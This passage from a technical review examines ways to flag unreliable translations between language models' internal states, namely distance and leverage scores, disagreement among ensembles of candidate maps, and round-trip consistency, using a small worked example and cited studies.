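Adding anchors only slowly reduces the chance that a new state falls outside their hull. In any one coordinate, a new state of the same kind falls outside the range of n anchors with probability 2/(n + 1). With 5,400 anchors and 3,584 coordinates that vary independently, the chance that it stays within range in every coordinate is (5,399/5,401)³⁵⁸⁴, or about 27%, and lying inside the hull is a stricter condition. Real states vary in far fewer independent ways, so this calculation exaggerates the problem. The hull is also the wrong test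 for a linear map. In the small example, (0.8, 0.8, 0) lies outside the hull, but its translation error is only 0.05.

The distance threshold should depend on the number of coordinates. The average squared Mahalanobis distance of ordinary states equals the number of coordinates, so an ordinary state with 3,584 coordinates typically has a distance of about 60. The default limit of 2 in *reward-lens* would suit a single coordinate, but with ten normally distributed coordinates, about 95% of ordinary states exceed it.

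A leverage threshold should be based on states held out of the fit, not on the anchors' own scores. An anchor's leverage can't exceed 1, because the anchor is part of XᵀX, but a new state's leverage can, even if the state comes from the same source as the anchors. If states varied equally in 3,584 directions, 83% of a new state's squared length would, on average, lie outside the span of 600 anchors. A threshold based on the anchors' scores would then flag almost every new state.

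### The choice of coordinates

Most of these scores also depend on the units of each coordinate. Suppose the source model stored its third coordinate at a tenth of the scale. Query A would become (0.5, 0, 0.2). The anchors, the fitted map and the translation error of 2 would stay the same. But the distance to the nearest anchor would fall from 2.06 to 0.54, well within the ordinary range. Leverage would fall from 40.1 to 0.52, barely above the anchors' 0.476.

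Pure Mahalanobis distance doesn't change when a coordinate is rescaled, but it is undefined in directions where the anchors don't vary. The anchors provide no estimate of the normal scale in those directions. A larger collection of source states could provide one, and collecting it would not require running the target model.

### What detectors achieve on language models

Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026), in *AP-OOD*, tested both main scores on PEGASUS, a language model trained to summarise BBC news. They averaged the model's states over all the tokens (word pieces) in a text and measured how well distance separated BBC articles from other texts:

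| Other texts | AUROC, Mahalanobis | AUROC, nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail articles | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| Newsroom articles | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| Reddit posts | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| SAMSum chats | 1.00 | 0.99 |

Chats are easy to tell from news, but one publisher's news is hard to tell from another's. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of BBC articles, Mahalanobis distance missed 92% of the CNN and Daily Mail articles and nearest-neighbour distance missed 99%. Mahalanobis distance did better here, but nearest-neighbour distance had the higher average (0.88 against 0.86) on the states from which the model generated its summaries.

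Averaging caused part of the trouble, because a text with token states (1, 1) and (−1, −1) has the same average as one with (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Hofmann and colleagues' own method learns which tokens to weight, and it raised the AUROC on CNN and Daily Mail articles to 0.97. For translation, this suggests scoring each state the map will receive, rather than their average over a text.

A distance score can also rank states backwards. *Useful Features, Backward Scores* (Saghir, 2026) used nine numbers per text to summarise how the states of Qwen3-0.6B change from layer to layer. With ordinary tweets as the reference, the distance score had an AUROC of 0.444 for detecting hateful ones, which is worse than guessing. The nine numbers did contain information about hatefulness, because a classifier trained on labelled examples of them reached 0.644. The distance score worked on spam, with an AUROC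 of 0.742.

This happens because a group's average squared distance from the reference is the squared distance of the group's centre plus the group's spread around that centre. The hateful tweets had a more distant centre but formed a tighter cluster, so many of them lay closer to the reference than ordinary tweets did. The small example has the same weakness. All four anchors lie at the edge of the region they cover, so a tight cluster of foreign states around (0.5, 0, 0) would have lower leverage than any anchor.

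Saghir also found that text length can make a detector look better than it is. One score separated spam from ordinary messages with an AUROC of 0.919, but the AUROC fell to 0.530 when the messages were of similar length.

### The general criticism

Backward rankings have been known for longer in image models. *Do deep generative models know what they don't know?* (Nalisnick et al., 2018) showed that a model trained to estimate the probability of images can assign higher probability to images from a different dataset than to images from the one it was trained on.

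Li and colleagues argue that such failures all occur because a density model supplies only p(x), which measures how common x is in familiar data. Judging whether x is foreign requires the ratio p(x | foreign)/p(x), which compares how common x is in foreign and familiar data. Unlike this ratio, p(x) also changes with the coordinate system.

Li and colleagues illustrate this with familiar data centred on 0 and foreign data centred on 2, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar data has an AUROC of 0.86. If the model's centre moves far to the left, it fits the familiar data very badly, but its AUROC rises to 0.92 because it now ranks points by how far right they lie. Similarly, with real image features, the fit got worse and detection improved as they replaced the estimated covariance with a cruder one.

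Li and colleagues also found that the useful directions depend on what one is trying to detect. Mahalanobis distance improved by more than 10 percentage points on average when they restricted it to the best directions, which they chose using the foreign images. But for one of the models, directions chosen for one foreign dataset made detection worse on two others. One can't tell which directions to use without examples of the foreign data.

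*Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) offers a partial reply, tracing one poor result to a badly built benchmark. The benchmark's supposedly foreign set included a class the model had been trained on, and fixing this raised the AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911. Some reported failures are therefore mistakes in testing, but this doesn't rebut the main argument. The paper presents the two findings as complementary and supports the result about covariance.

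The criticism seems less damaging for translation maps than for image classifiers, at least for errors like Query A's. The aim is to find states that the map handles badly, wherever they came from. For a linear map, the anchors determine which directions are unconstrained, and leverage measures those directions without any foreign examples. The criticism applies fully to Query B, because the source state doesn't contain the information a detector would need.

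### Distance and actual error

None of these experiments compared a state's distance from the anchors with the error of its translation. Hofmann and colleagues, Saghir, and Li and colleagues mostly scored their detectors on how well they identified texts or images from the designated foreign dataset, and Liu and Chen used planted pathways.

In studies of other tasks, distance does not reliably predict performance. Rainey and colleagues trained networks to recognise vehicles in simulated radar images with heavy noise. The distance alarm flagged 48% to 92% of the same kind of images without the noise, though the networks still classified them well. It flagged only 16% to 32% of real radar images, on which the networks were less accurate. *Detecting the Machine* (2026) reports a similar mismatch for detectors of AI-written text. The detectors tended to lose less accuracy on language models whose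 text was farther from the detectors' training data, by three different measures of distance.

*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) contains the test closest to translation. Bakker and Louizos trained probes on one model's relative coordinates, which are based on angles to the anchors, and applied them to other models without retraining. Two of their datasets, BeaverTails (curated prompts) and Toxic-chat (real conversations), contain safe and unsafe exchanges. Even within a single model, a probe trained on BeaverTails scored 17.3 AUROC points lower on Toxic-chat than a probe trained on Toxic-chat itself. In the other direction, the gap was 9.3 points.

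On average, the nearest anchor was 69 degrees away in the harder direction and 68 in the easier one. The difference has the expected sign but is tiny, and Bakker and Louizos say that distance is "not an established general predictor" of how well a probe transfers. They compared whole datasets, so their result cannot show whether distance identifies the individual queries that go wrong. Taking half the anchors from each dataset made the two directions nearly equal across models but did not raise the average.

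Another of their results is harder to explain by distance from the anchors. A probe that predicts whether a model will solve a maths problem correctly had an AUROC of only 0.52 on GPT-OSS-20B, while a probe trained on that model reached 0.78. The anchors and the test problems came from the same collection, so unfamiliar problems are an unlikely cause of the low score.

*GeoQ* (2026) ties distance more closely to error by using errors measured nearby. For models that approximate scientific simulations, it averages the known errors at the query's nearest anchors, then adds a learned correction based on distance and local coverage. The same approach could work for a translation map, since every anchor comes with its true target state. But the errors should come from pairs kept out of the fit, because the map has already adapted to the anchors it was fitted on.

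## Disagreement among several candidate maps

Many different maps can fit the same anchors equally well and still translate a distant query quite differently. This suggests a second check. Fit several candidate maps (an ensemble), translate the query with each one, and distrust the result if the translations are far apart. With K maps g₁ to g_K, whose average translation is ḡ(q), the usual score is

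spread(q)² = (1/K) Σₖ ‖gₖ(q) − ḡ(q)‖²

The spread is the root-mean-square distance of the translations from their average. Like a distance score, it doesn't require running the target model on the query. Curved maps that agree near the anchors may separate farther out, and the spread can detect this separation, which distance scores don't measure.

### Where the candidates come from

The simplest way to produce candidate maps is the bootstrap, which fits each map to a different resample of the anchors. Each resample has as many anchors as the original set, drawn with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. The spread among the maps' translations measures how much a translation depends on which anchors happened to be available.

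New random seeds can also produce different maps when the maps are trained by gradient descent, but not with ridge regression or Procrustes, whose formulas give the same map every time. For a linear map, the gradient of the squared error is 2Xᵀ(XW − Y), which is zero along any direction in which the anchors don't vary. In the small example, training therefore leaves the third row of W at its random starting values, and the maps disagree about Query A by an amount that depends on the scale of those values. Weight decay, the gradient-descent version of the ridge penalty, gradually shrinks those values to zero and removes the disagreement. Maps from different seeds can also disagree because some training runs failed, as most of Jha and colleagues' runs did for their unrelated pair of models.

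Comparing different types of map helps when they fill in missing directions by different rules. Ridge deletes the third coordinate of Query A, while Procrustes keeps it or flips its sign, so their translations are about 2 apart. But if the true map cubes the first coordinate, both translate (3, 0, 0) to nearly the same, badly wrong point, and no linear candidate would reveal the error.

One can also fit maps from several layers of the source model to the same target layer. This adds information about the input, since a feature missing from one layer may be present in another, so the method could catch some errors like Query B's. However, some layers translate worse than others on every input, and the disagreement this causes is weak evidence about any particular query.

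Dropout can substitute for an ensemble and takes less compute. It switches off random units of a single trained network each time the network runs. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proved that duplicating the whole training set leaves dropout's distribution of predictions unchanged, so the spread of those predictions doesn't reliably shrink as the training data grows.

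### When agreement proves the translation right

Agreement among candidate maps can prove a translation correct if the true map belongs to a known class, such as the linear maps, and the anchors contain no noise. The true map then belongs to the version space, which is the set of all maps in the class that reproduce every anchor exactly. If all the maps in this set give the same translation of a query, that translation is correct. If their translations all lie within ε of one another, each is within ε of the correct one.

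*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) describes a learner that may answer "I don't know" a limited number of times and observes the right answer each time it does. Every prediction it makes must be accurate to within ε, and the probability of any failure in a whole run must be at most δ. If the hypothesis class is finite, the learner can keep a list of the hypotheses that remain possible and predict only when all of them agree. Each "I don't know" then eliminates at least one hypothesis, so a class of 100 hypotheses allows at most 99 such answers. For a translation map, "I don't know" would mean running the target model on the input and adding the new pair to the anchors. *Reliable prediction*, a post on AI alignment, discusses the same rule for a system that predicts people's answers and gathers more data when it can't do so reliably.

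One example in *Knows What It Knows* closely resembles Query A. The cost of each step in an agent's journey is a weighted sum of three known features. The agent has seen that a step with features [1, 1, 1] costs 3 and one with [1, 0, 0] costs 1. It can infer by subtraction that [0, 1, 1] costs 2, but its observations don't constrain the cost of [0, 0, 1]. Ordinary regression might assign a weight of 1 to each feature, which fits both observations. The agent would then estimate that one path costs 14 when it costs 12, and keep taking another that costs 13.

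El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, studied the same rule for classifiers. Accepting an input only when the whole version space agrees guarantees zero errors, and they proved that no other rule with that guarantee accepts more inputs. For a finite class, the share of inputs rejected shrinks in proportion to 1/m, where m is the number of training examples. For an infinite class, the rule may reject every input, as it does with linear classifiers under some input distributions.

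El-Yaniv and Wiener also showed that the rule doesn't require building the ensemble. For linear classifiers, one can add the new input to the training data once with each label and reject it if a linear classifier can still fit each version. The test for linear translation maps is equally simple, because the maps that fit the anchors exactly all agree on a query only if it lies in the anchors' span.

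In the small example, if the true map is the identity, this test correctly accepts (3, 0, 0) and rejects Query A. However, it wrongly accepts Query B, and if the true map cubes the first coordinate, it is also wrong to accept (3, 0, 0). In both errors, the true relationship lies outside the class.

Noise is another difficulty, because there may then be no map in the class that fits the anchors exactly. Li, Littman and Walsh allow for noise in linear regression, but their bound on the number of "I don't know" answers then grows with the cube of the number of coordinates rather than linearly. For 3,584 coordinates, the cube is about 46 billion.

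The guarantee also requires the ensemble to represent every map that fits the anchors. Ten resampled maps fall far short of this, and a thousand might be no better.

### How an ensemble agrees on a wrong translation

Take the four original anchors, resample them many times, and fit a ridge map with λ = 0.1 to each resample. Every anchor has a third coordinate of zero, so every resample does too. More generally, let v be any direction in the null space, and let X′ and Y′ be the resampled anchor pairs. Since X′v = 0,

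(X′ᵀX′ + λI)v = λv

and the fitted map W′ therefore satisfies

vᵀW′ = vᵀ(X′ᵀX′ + λI)⁻¹X′ᵀY′ = (X′v)ᵀY′/λ = 0

Every map in the ensemble returns exactly 0 for the third coordinate of Query A, where the true value is 2, and adding more maps does not change this. If n of the four draws come from the first axis, the translation of Query A is (0.5n/(n + 0.1), 0, 0). The first coordinate is between 0.45 and 0.49, except in the one resample in 16 that contains no anchor from the first axis, where it is 0.

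The members agree because they share a penalty, and resampling the anchors doesn't change it. A Bayesian linear map uses the same penalty differently, as a statement of how large the entries of W are likely to be. Suppose that each entry has a normal distribution around zero with standard deviation τ, and that each target coordinate contains noise with standard deviation s. Given the anchors, each column w of W then has the covariance

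Cov(w) = (XᵀX/s² + I/τ²)⁻¹ = s²(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹, where λ = s²/τ²

The variance of each coordinate of the translation is therefore

qᵀ Cov(w) q = s² qᵀ(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹q = s² h(q)

which is the noise variance times the leverage. The table compares the two kinds of spread, with τ = 1 and s² = 0.1 so that λ is again 0.1. The Bayesian column combines the variance of all three coordinates.

| State | Translation error | Spread of resampled ridge maps | Spread of the Bayesian map |
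|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor (1, 0, 0) | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.38 |
| (3, 0, 0) | 0.14 | 0.69 | 1.13 |
| Query A | 2.00 | 0.12 | 3.47 |
| Query B | 2.00 | 0.12 | 0.19 |

The resampled maps disagree less about Query A than about an anchor. The Bayesian spread is largest for Query A, even though the average Bayesian translation equals the ridge translation. Neither method flags Query B.

The resampled ensemble still fails when the anchors vary slightly in the third direction. With the two extra anchors at (0, 0, 0.1) and (0, 0, −0.1), Query A has an error of 1.67 but a spread of 0.21, which is less than the spread of 0.27 at the anchor (1, 0, 0).

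The absolute size of the Bayesian spread needs some caution, because in a direction without anchors it comes entirely from τ. Choosing τ = 0.1 and s² = 0.001 would make every spread ten times smaller without changing λ, the translations or the ranking of queries.

Neural networks trained from different seeds can have a similar problem. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), on networks that approximate engineering simulations, warns that strongly correlated ensemble members give a narrow spread even when their shared prediction is inaccurate. *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers* (2025) defines a measure of this called average wrong agreement, the share of comparisons between two members in which both give the same wrong answer. For translation maps, two answers could count as the same if they are within the tolerance of each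 other. With a tolerance of 0.25, 88% of pairs of resampled maps agree about Query A and are both wrong.

### Pulling each map towards a different guess

Osband and colleagues met the shared-penalty problem in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards. If no reward has turned up so far, every member of a resampled ensemble may learn to predict zero reward everywhere, which gives the agent no reason to explore. Their remedy is to give each member its own random guess. For a linear translation map, member k minimises

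‖XW − (Y + Eₖ)‖² + λ‖W − Pₖ‖²

where Eₖ is random noise with standard deviation s and Pₖ is a random map whose entries have standard deviation τ. In a null direction v, the solution satisfies vᵀWₖ = vᵀPₖ, so each member keeps its own guess there. Where the anchors vary a lot, they override the guess. Osband and colleagues proved that the members of such an ensemble are exact samples from the Bayesian posterior. With enough members, the spread for Query A would approach the 3.47 in the table.

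For a linear map, this is a slow way of calculating leverage. The method is more useful for neural networks, which have no such formula. Osband and colleagues add a fixed random network to each trainable network in an ensemble, then train the latter so that the sum fits the data. They tested this on problems with N steps, up to 60, in which only one of 2ᴺ strategies earns the reward. Only the ensembles with added random networks succeeded on the longer problems, and pulling the weights towards random values gave little or no benefit. On a task of swinging up and balancing a pole, theirs was the only method compared that ever earned a positive reward. These experiments measured exploration, not error detection, but the exploration depended on ensemble members disagreeing about unfamiliar situations.

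Random guesses also cause false alarms. Suppose the target model ignores the third coordinate, which is equally consistent with the four anchors. The ridge translation of Query A is then off by only 0.02, but its spread is still 3.47.

### Training maps to disagree

A more deliberate approach is to search for maps that fit the anchors but differ on the queries. Two methods for classifiers work this way, using unlabelled examples of the unfamiliar inputs. *Agree to Disagree* (Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues, 2022) trains one network normally and then a second with an extra penalty for agreeing with the first on the unlabelled inputs. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) trains several output layers on one shared network and pushes their predictions on the unlabelled inputs towards statistical independence.

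Both papers start from the observation that separately trained networks tend to learn the same simple rule. Pagliardini and colleagues demonstrated this with coloured digits. Colour and shape predicted the label equally well in training, but the colours were random in the test. A normally trained network was right 12.3% of the time, close to guessing, because it had learned only colour. The better of two networks trained with their method reached 90.2%.

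Training networks to disagree also made ensembles less confident about unfamiliar pictures. Pagliardini and colleagues trained ensembles of four networks on five categories of photograph and tested them on photographs from a different collection. Ordinary ensembles and dropout often gave their chosen category a probability above 0.9, while the ensembles trained to disagree mostly stayed below 0.7. On familiar pictures, the ensembles trained to disagree were 91.2% accurate, compared with 92% for ordinary ensembles.

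For a ridge map, one can calculate how far this search could go. Changing the best map W to W + Δ raises the ridge loss by exactly ‖XΔ‖² + λ‖Δ‖². If we accept any map whose loss is at most ε² above the minimum, the translation of q can move by up to

ε√h(q)

and some acceptable map moves it that far. The answer is again leverage. With ε = 0.1, Query A's translation can move by 0.63 and Query B's by 0.03. Training to disagree can therefore add something only when the candidates are curved.

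False alarms are a bigger danger here, because maps trained to differ on some queries may differ whether or not the original translation was wrong. Lee, Yao and Finn describe an extreme case, a classifier and its exact opposite, which disagree on every unlabelled input while relying on the same features. Pagliardini and colleagues warn that if the unlabelled inputs are easy to tell apart from the training data, the second network can learn to recognise them without learning any new feature. It could then contradict the first network on all of them. A flexible map fitted on maths problems and trained to disagree on legal questions might well do this.

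Lee, Yao and Finn deal with the ambiguity by getting correct answers for a few of the most disputed inputs, 16 by default, and keeping the output layer that does best on them. For translation, this would mean running the target model on those inputs, which could also reveal whether the disputed translations were wrong.

The search can also miss disagreement. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (Marchant, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) proves that existing losses for training two classifiers to disagree under changed conditions can fail to find the greatest disagreement, and proposes a corrected loss. If two maps trained to disagree still agree on a query, the training may have failed.

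### How well disagreement works in other tasks

An early test in machine translation between human languages gave encouraging results. Xiao, Gomez and Gal (2020), in *Wat zei je?*, trained a German-to-English model on 4.6 million sentence pairs and then gave it Dutch sentences, which share many words with German. They used dropout to sample ten translations of each sentence and measured how much these differed, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 10,000 (no overlap). Grouped by length, the German sentences averaged between 1,503 and 2,794 and the Dutch ones between 4,772 and 7,043, so every Dutch group showed much more disagreement than any German group.

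Lower disagreement also went with better translations of the German sentences. Xiao and colleagues scored translations by BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation. The 20% of sentences with the least disagreement had a BLEU score of 42.9, compared with 32.1 for a random 20%. But in tests translating ordinary English sentences into German, the model's own confidence did slightly better than disagreement when training data was plentiful. Disagreement was more useful when training data was scarce or the input was unfamiliar. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that their disagreement score may underestimate uncertainty and miss some unfamiliar inputs.

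More recent tests on images also find that ensembles help most under changed conditions. *Reliability analysis for BraTS-GoAT segmentation* (2026) used three networks, trained from different seeds, to outline brain tumours in scans. On ordinary scans, the ensemble was only slightly more reliable than one network. On artificially corrupted scans, disagreement among the networks rose even when a single network's confidence did not change. The disagreement was small in absolute terms, so it had to be compared with its level on ordinary scans.

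*Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) compared a single network, dropout, an ensemble of separately trained networks, and an ensemble that uses fewer resources, on photographs in ten categories. The separately trained ensemble did best throughout, and it distinguished familiar from unfamiliar pictures with an AUROC of 0.92. But on heavily corrupted pictures its accuracy fell from 95% to 58%, and the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy grew from under 1 percentage point to 21.

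A simulation in *Disagreeing for All the Wrong Reasons* (Bernardino and Aparicio, 2026) helps explain when disagreement misses errors. Every member of the simulated ensemble received the same ambiguous signal about each case, plus some noise of its own. When a reviewer could check only 10% of the cases, choosing those with the most disagreement caught a share of the ensemble's errors 13 to 65 percentage points lower than choosing those where its average prediction was least certain. Adding members widened this gap. In the setting where the members' own noise varied most between cases, it grew from 13 points with three members to 57 with fifty. Averaging over more members cancels their separate noise, so most of the remaining errors come from the shared signal, which doesn't make the members disagree.

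A linear translation map returns a vector without a confidence estimate, so the alternative that did better in the simulation isn't available. But the result suggests that adding more maps to an ensemble may improve the translations without making unreliable ones easier to detect.

### Ensembles between language models

No published work seems to use disagreement among maps between language models' states as a sign that a translation is unreliable. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) compares several language models' answers rather than translated states, and finds that disagreement between the models reliably identifies confident wrong answers.

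*KV Cache Translation across Heterogeneous Large Language Models* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes the nearest thing to an ensemble of maps. Its system takes the intermediate results that one small Llama, Gemma or Qwen model stores while reading a text and translates them for another. For each token, a routing function selects some of the translators and takes a weighted average of their outputs. Using the translations, the target models averaged 57.6% accuracy on multiple-choice and similar questions, 95% of what they achieved by reading the text themselves. The spread among the selected translators' outputs would be easy to compute, but it might not be a good warning of a bad translation, because the routing encourages translators to specialise in different tokens. They could disagree because one of them is outside its speciality.

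One existing result would make a good test of an ensemble. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) used a map to translate steering vectors from a small Gemma model to a larger one. Steering vectors change a model's behaviour when added to its states, and these ones changed the language of its replies. The translated vectors worked well for some languages and poorly for others. If several maps fitted on the same anchors each translated these vectors, their translations should differ more for the languages where the vectors worked poorly. If they don't, the maps probably share the same error.

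## Translating there and back

Another way to check a translation is to reverse it. Alongside the forward map F, which takes source states to target states, fit a backward map G from target states to source states. Send the query q through F, send the result through G, and measure how far the returned state is from q. This distance is the round-trip error:

r(q) = ‖q − G(F(q))‖

The hope is that if F sends a query to the wrong place, the query will also come back to the wrong place. The check doesn't require running the target model on the query, and the anchor pairs already contain the data for fitting both maps. *Round-Trip Consistency* (Scheinker, 2026) traces the idea to video analysis, where researchers track a point forward and then backward through the frames and distrust the track if the point doesn't return to where it started.

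### Where the backward map comes from

The check is worthless if G exactly inverts F, because every query then returns to its starting point, however bad its translation. This happens when F is an invertible matrix W and G is its inverse, or when F is a Procrustes map and G is its transpose, since transposing a rotation reverses it. Scheinker warns that a model whose backward map is the exact inverse of its forward map returns every input exactly and "measures nothing".

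G therefore needs its own fit, but with Procrustes this changes little. The reverse fit starts from YᵀX, the transpose of the matrix used in the forward fit. On the same anchors, it returns the transpose of the forward map, except perhaps in directions the anchors don't determine. Gupta, Kansal and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning*, when they tested rotations between models that embed both images and text. They fitted each direction on its own random 95% of the training pairs, and the round trip preserved nearly all of the original model's classification accuracy. But two such subsets share at least 90% of all the pairs, so the two maps would nearly undo each other even where both were wrong.

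Least squares has a less obvious version of the problem. When there are fewer anchors than coordinates, as with Armstrong and colleagues' maths problems, least squares can reproduce every anchor exactly in both directions, including any noise. A query in the anchors' span is a weighted sum of anchor states, so F maps it to the same weighted sum of their target states, and G maps that back to the query. The round-trip error is therefore zero even if noise has made the translation inaccurate.

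The same happens in the small example with the two extra anchors and their noisy targets. The backward map divides third coordinates by the same 1.5 that the forward map multiplies them by, so Query A returns exactly to its starting point, although its translation is off by 1. Fitting F and G on separate halves of the anchors would break this link, because each half has its own noise, but it would leave each map with only half the data.

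### Round trips in the small example

With the original four anchors and λ = 0.1, fitting ridge regression separately in each direction gives the same matrix both times. Query A comes back as about (0.45, 0, 0), a round-trip error of 2.00. The round-trip check therefore catches query A, which the ensemble of resampled maps missed.

The table also includes a Procrustes map whose third axis has the wrong sign, with its transpose as the backward map. In the third row, the true map cubes the first coordinate. In the other rows, the true targets are the same as before.

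| State | Ridge: translation error | Ridge: round-trip error | Procrustes: translation error | Procrustes: round-trip error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor (1, 0, 0) | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0 | 0 |
| (3, 0, 0) | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0 | 0 |
| (3, 0, 0), if the true map cubes | 24.14 | 0.28 | 24.00 | 0 |
| Query A | 2.00 | 2.00 | 4.00 | 0 |
| Query B | 2.00 | 0.05 | 2.00 | 0 |

For the ridge maps, it helps to divide the round-trip error by the query's length. This gives 9% for every state in the anchors' plane, including (3, 0, 0) and Query B, and 97% for Query A.

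Ridge flags Query A because the backward map always returns a weighted sum of the anchors' source states, which lies in their span. The round-trip error is therefore at least the query's distance from that span, which is 2 for Query A. A distance check that measures the share of a query outside the anchors' main directions already detects this, so the round trip adds little here.

The Procrustes result is much worse, because the translation of Query A is off by 4 while its round-trip error is 0. Choosing the sign of the third axis at random in each direction wouldn't solve this. The round-trip error would be 0 when the two signs agreed and 4 when they differed, but in both cases the forward sign would be wrong half the time. Repeating the fits many times would at least show that the anchors don't determine the sign.

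Query B passes with either kind of map because its source state and translation are both ordinary, and the backward map returns it as it would any other ordinary state.

The check can also flag good translations. If the target model doesn't use the third coordinate, the ridge translation of Query A is nearly right, but its round-trip error is still 2.00 because the target state has no third coordinate to translate back. Similarly, the middle location in de Blanc's corridor often fails to return to itself because four locations can't keep five distinct. Translating to a smaller model should often have this effect. A linear round trip from 3,584 coordinates through 2,048 loses at least 1,536 dimensions, even with the best possible maps. The threshold should therefore come from the round-trip errors of ordinary states held out of both fits, because those errors already include the usual loss.

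### What a small round-trip error proves

A small round-trip error limits the translation error only if the backward map behaves well. Let y be the query's true target state and ŷ = F(q) its translation. The limit depends on two properties of G:

- μ is the smallest factor by which G changes distances, so ‖G(a) − G(b)‖ ≥ μ‖a − b‖ for any target states a and b under consideration.
- δ is the error G makes on the true target state, ‖G(y) − q‖.

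By the definition of μ and the triangle inequality,

μ‖ŷ − y‖ ≤ ‖G(ŷ) − G(y)‖ ≤ ‖G(ŷ) − q‖ + ‖q − G(y)‖ = r + δ

and therefore

translation error ≤ (r + δ)/μ

This is a one-step version of a bound that Scheinker proved for simulators. In that bound, G acts once per simulated step, so μ becomes μⁱ after i steps. When μ is below 1, the guarantee weakens quickly as the simulation gets longer.

For a linear G, μ is easy to calculate from the matrix. But δ is hard to calculate for a new query because y is unknown. Measuring δ on held-out anchor pairs shows how well G works on ordinary target states, but it doesn't constrain δ for a query outside the support.

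The Procrustes map with the wrong sign shows the danger of relying on the value of δ measured on the anchors. The map preserves distances, so μ is 1, and the round-trip error is 0. The backward map sends the true target (0.5, 0, 2) to (0.5, 0, −2), so δ is 4. The bound is therefore 4, which equals the translation error. But δ is 0 on every anchor, and using that value instead would give a false guarantee that the translation is perfect.

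Query B's two possible target states share one source state, so an accurate backward map must send both to that state, which makes μ zero and the bound infinite. The same happens whenever the target state contains information that the source state lacks. A better backward map cannot help, because any map that sends the two targets to different places must get at least one of them wrong.

A large round-trip error is also ambiguous, because either map may have caused it. If G stretches distances by at most a factor L, the same reasoning gives r ≤ L × (translation error) + δ. In the ridge example, G maps even the true target of Query A to (0.476, 0, 0), so δ is 2.00, and the round-trip error would have been 2.00 even with a perfect forward translation.

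### Evidence from learned simulators

Scheinker tested the check on simulators that predict how a physical system changes over time. These simulators use each prediction as input for the next step, so their errors accumulate. Scheinker trained one network to run forward or backward in time, depending on a flag in its input. The network simulated a number of steps forward, then simulated the same number backward, starting from its last two predictions. The round-trip error is the difference between the states it ended at and the original starting states.

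The main test used 50 held-out simulations of a magnetised gas. At a fixed number of steps, the rank correlation between round-trip error and true error across simulations was 0.91 to 0.98. Within a single simulation, the correlation averaged 0.69. A formula fitted on training simulations predicted the true error from the round-trip error to within a factor of 1.29 in 95% of cases, compared with a factor of 1.92 when only the number of steps was used. The round trip therefore provided information beyond the fact that longer simulations are less accurate.

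Results on other systems varied a great deal:

| System | Rank correlation with true error at a fixed number of steps |
|---|---|
| Magnetised gas | 0.91–0.98 |
| Videos of faces | 0.79–0.81 |
| Turbulent fluid (Navier–Stokes) | 0.32–0.59 |
| Mixing of hot and cold gas | 0.11 |

Scheinker attributes the lowest figure to the similarity of the cases. The simulations of mixing gas differed in difficulty by only about 11%, compared with 28% for the magnetised gas, and random variation in the measurements hid most of that difference. Similarly, round-trip error in translation may separate good queries from terrible ones but be of little use for ranking queries that are about equally hard.

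Scheinker also tried an unfamiliar flow, a standard test case called the Orszag–Tang vortex. Its round-trip error, averaged over the whole simulation, separated it from the 50 ordinary simulations with an AUROC of 0.98. With only one unfamiliar case, this means only that its error was higher than that of 49 of the 50. The AUROC was 1 at 5 and 10 steps but fell to between 0.64 and 0.88 later, when the ordinary simulations had also accumulated large errors.

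An alternative score, the spread among five simulations with different random noise, ranked the cases the wrong way round. At 5 steps, the unfamiliar flow had a smaller spread than any of the 50 ordinary simulations, giving an AUROC of 0. This fits the earlier evidence that members of an ensemble can agree on a wrong answer. On the ordinary simulations, however, the spread predicted the size of the error slightly better than the round trip did. A single unfamiliar flow is also weak evidence for preferring one check to the other.

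Scheinker's experiment also differs from translation. Its forward and backward simulators are one model run in two directions, with the same weights and training simulations, and the states stay in one space throughout. A translation crosses between two models that may represent different things, and it takes one step each way instead of dozens. The experiment shows that round-trip error can track true error closely, but its correlations don't indicate how closely it would do so for a translation map.

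In an earlier use of round trips, one of the two maps was known exactly. Huang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Cycle Consistency-Based Uncertainty Quantification of Neural Networks in Inverse Imaging Problems*, studied networks that reconstruct an image from indirect measurements. As Scheinker describes it, they paired the network with the known physical process that turns an image into measurements, and used the round-trip error to estimate uncertainty and flag unfamiliar inputs. If the round trip starts from a measurement, this physical process is the backward map, and δ is no larger than the measurement noise. Different images may still produce the same measurement, so μ can be zero. Between two language models, neither map has a known formula.

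### Changes that cancel on the way back

Take any pair of maps F and G, and any invertible change R of the target space. Apply R after F, and undo it before G:

F′(q) = R(F(q)) and G′(y) = G(R⁻¹(y))

Then G′(F′(q)) = G(F(q)) for every query. The translations can be completely different, but each round-trip error is exactly the same.

The anchors rule out some of these changes. If F already translates the anchors correctly, R must leave those translations unchanged, but it can do anything elsewhere. It could flip the third axis in the small example, or cube the first coordinate on the way out, with the cube root taken on the way back. With the cubed map, every query still returns perfectly, so neither the round trip nor the anchors can be used to tell that map from the identity.

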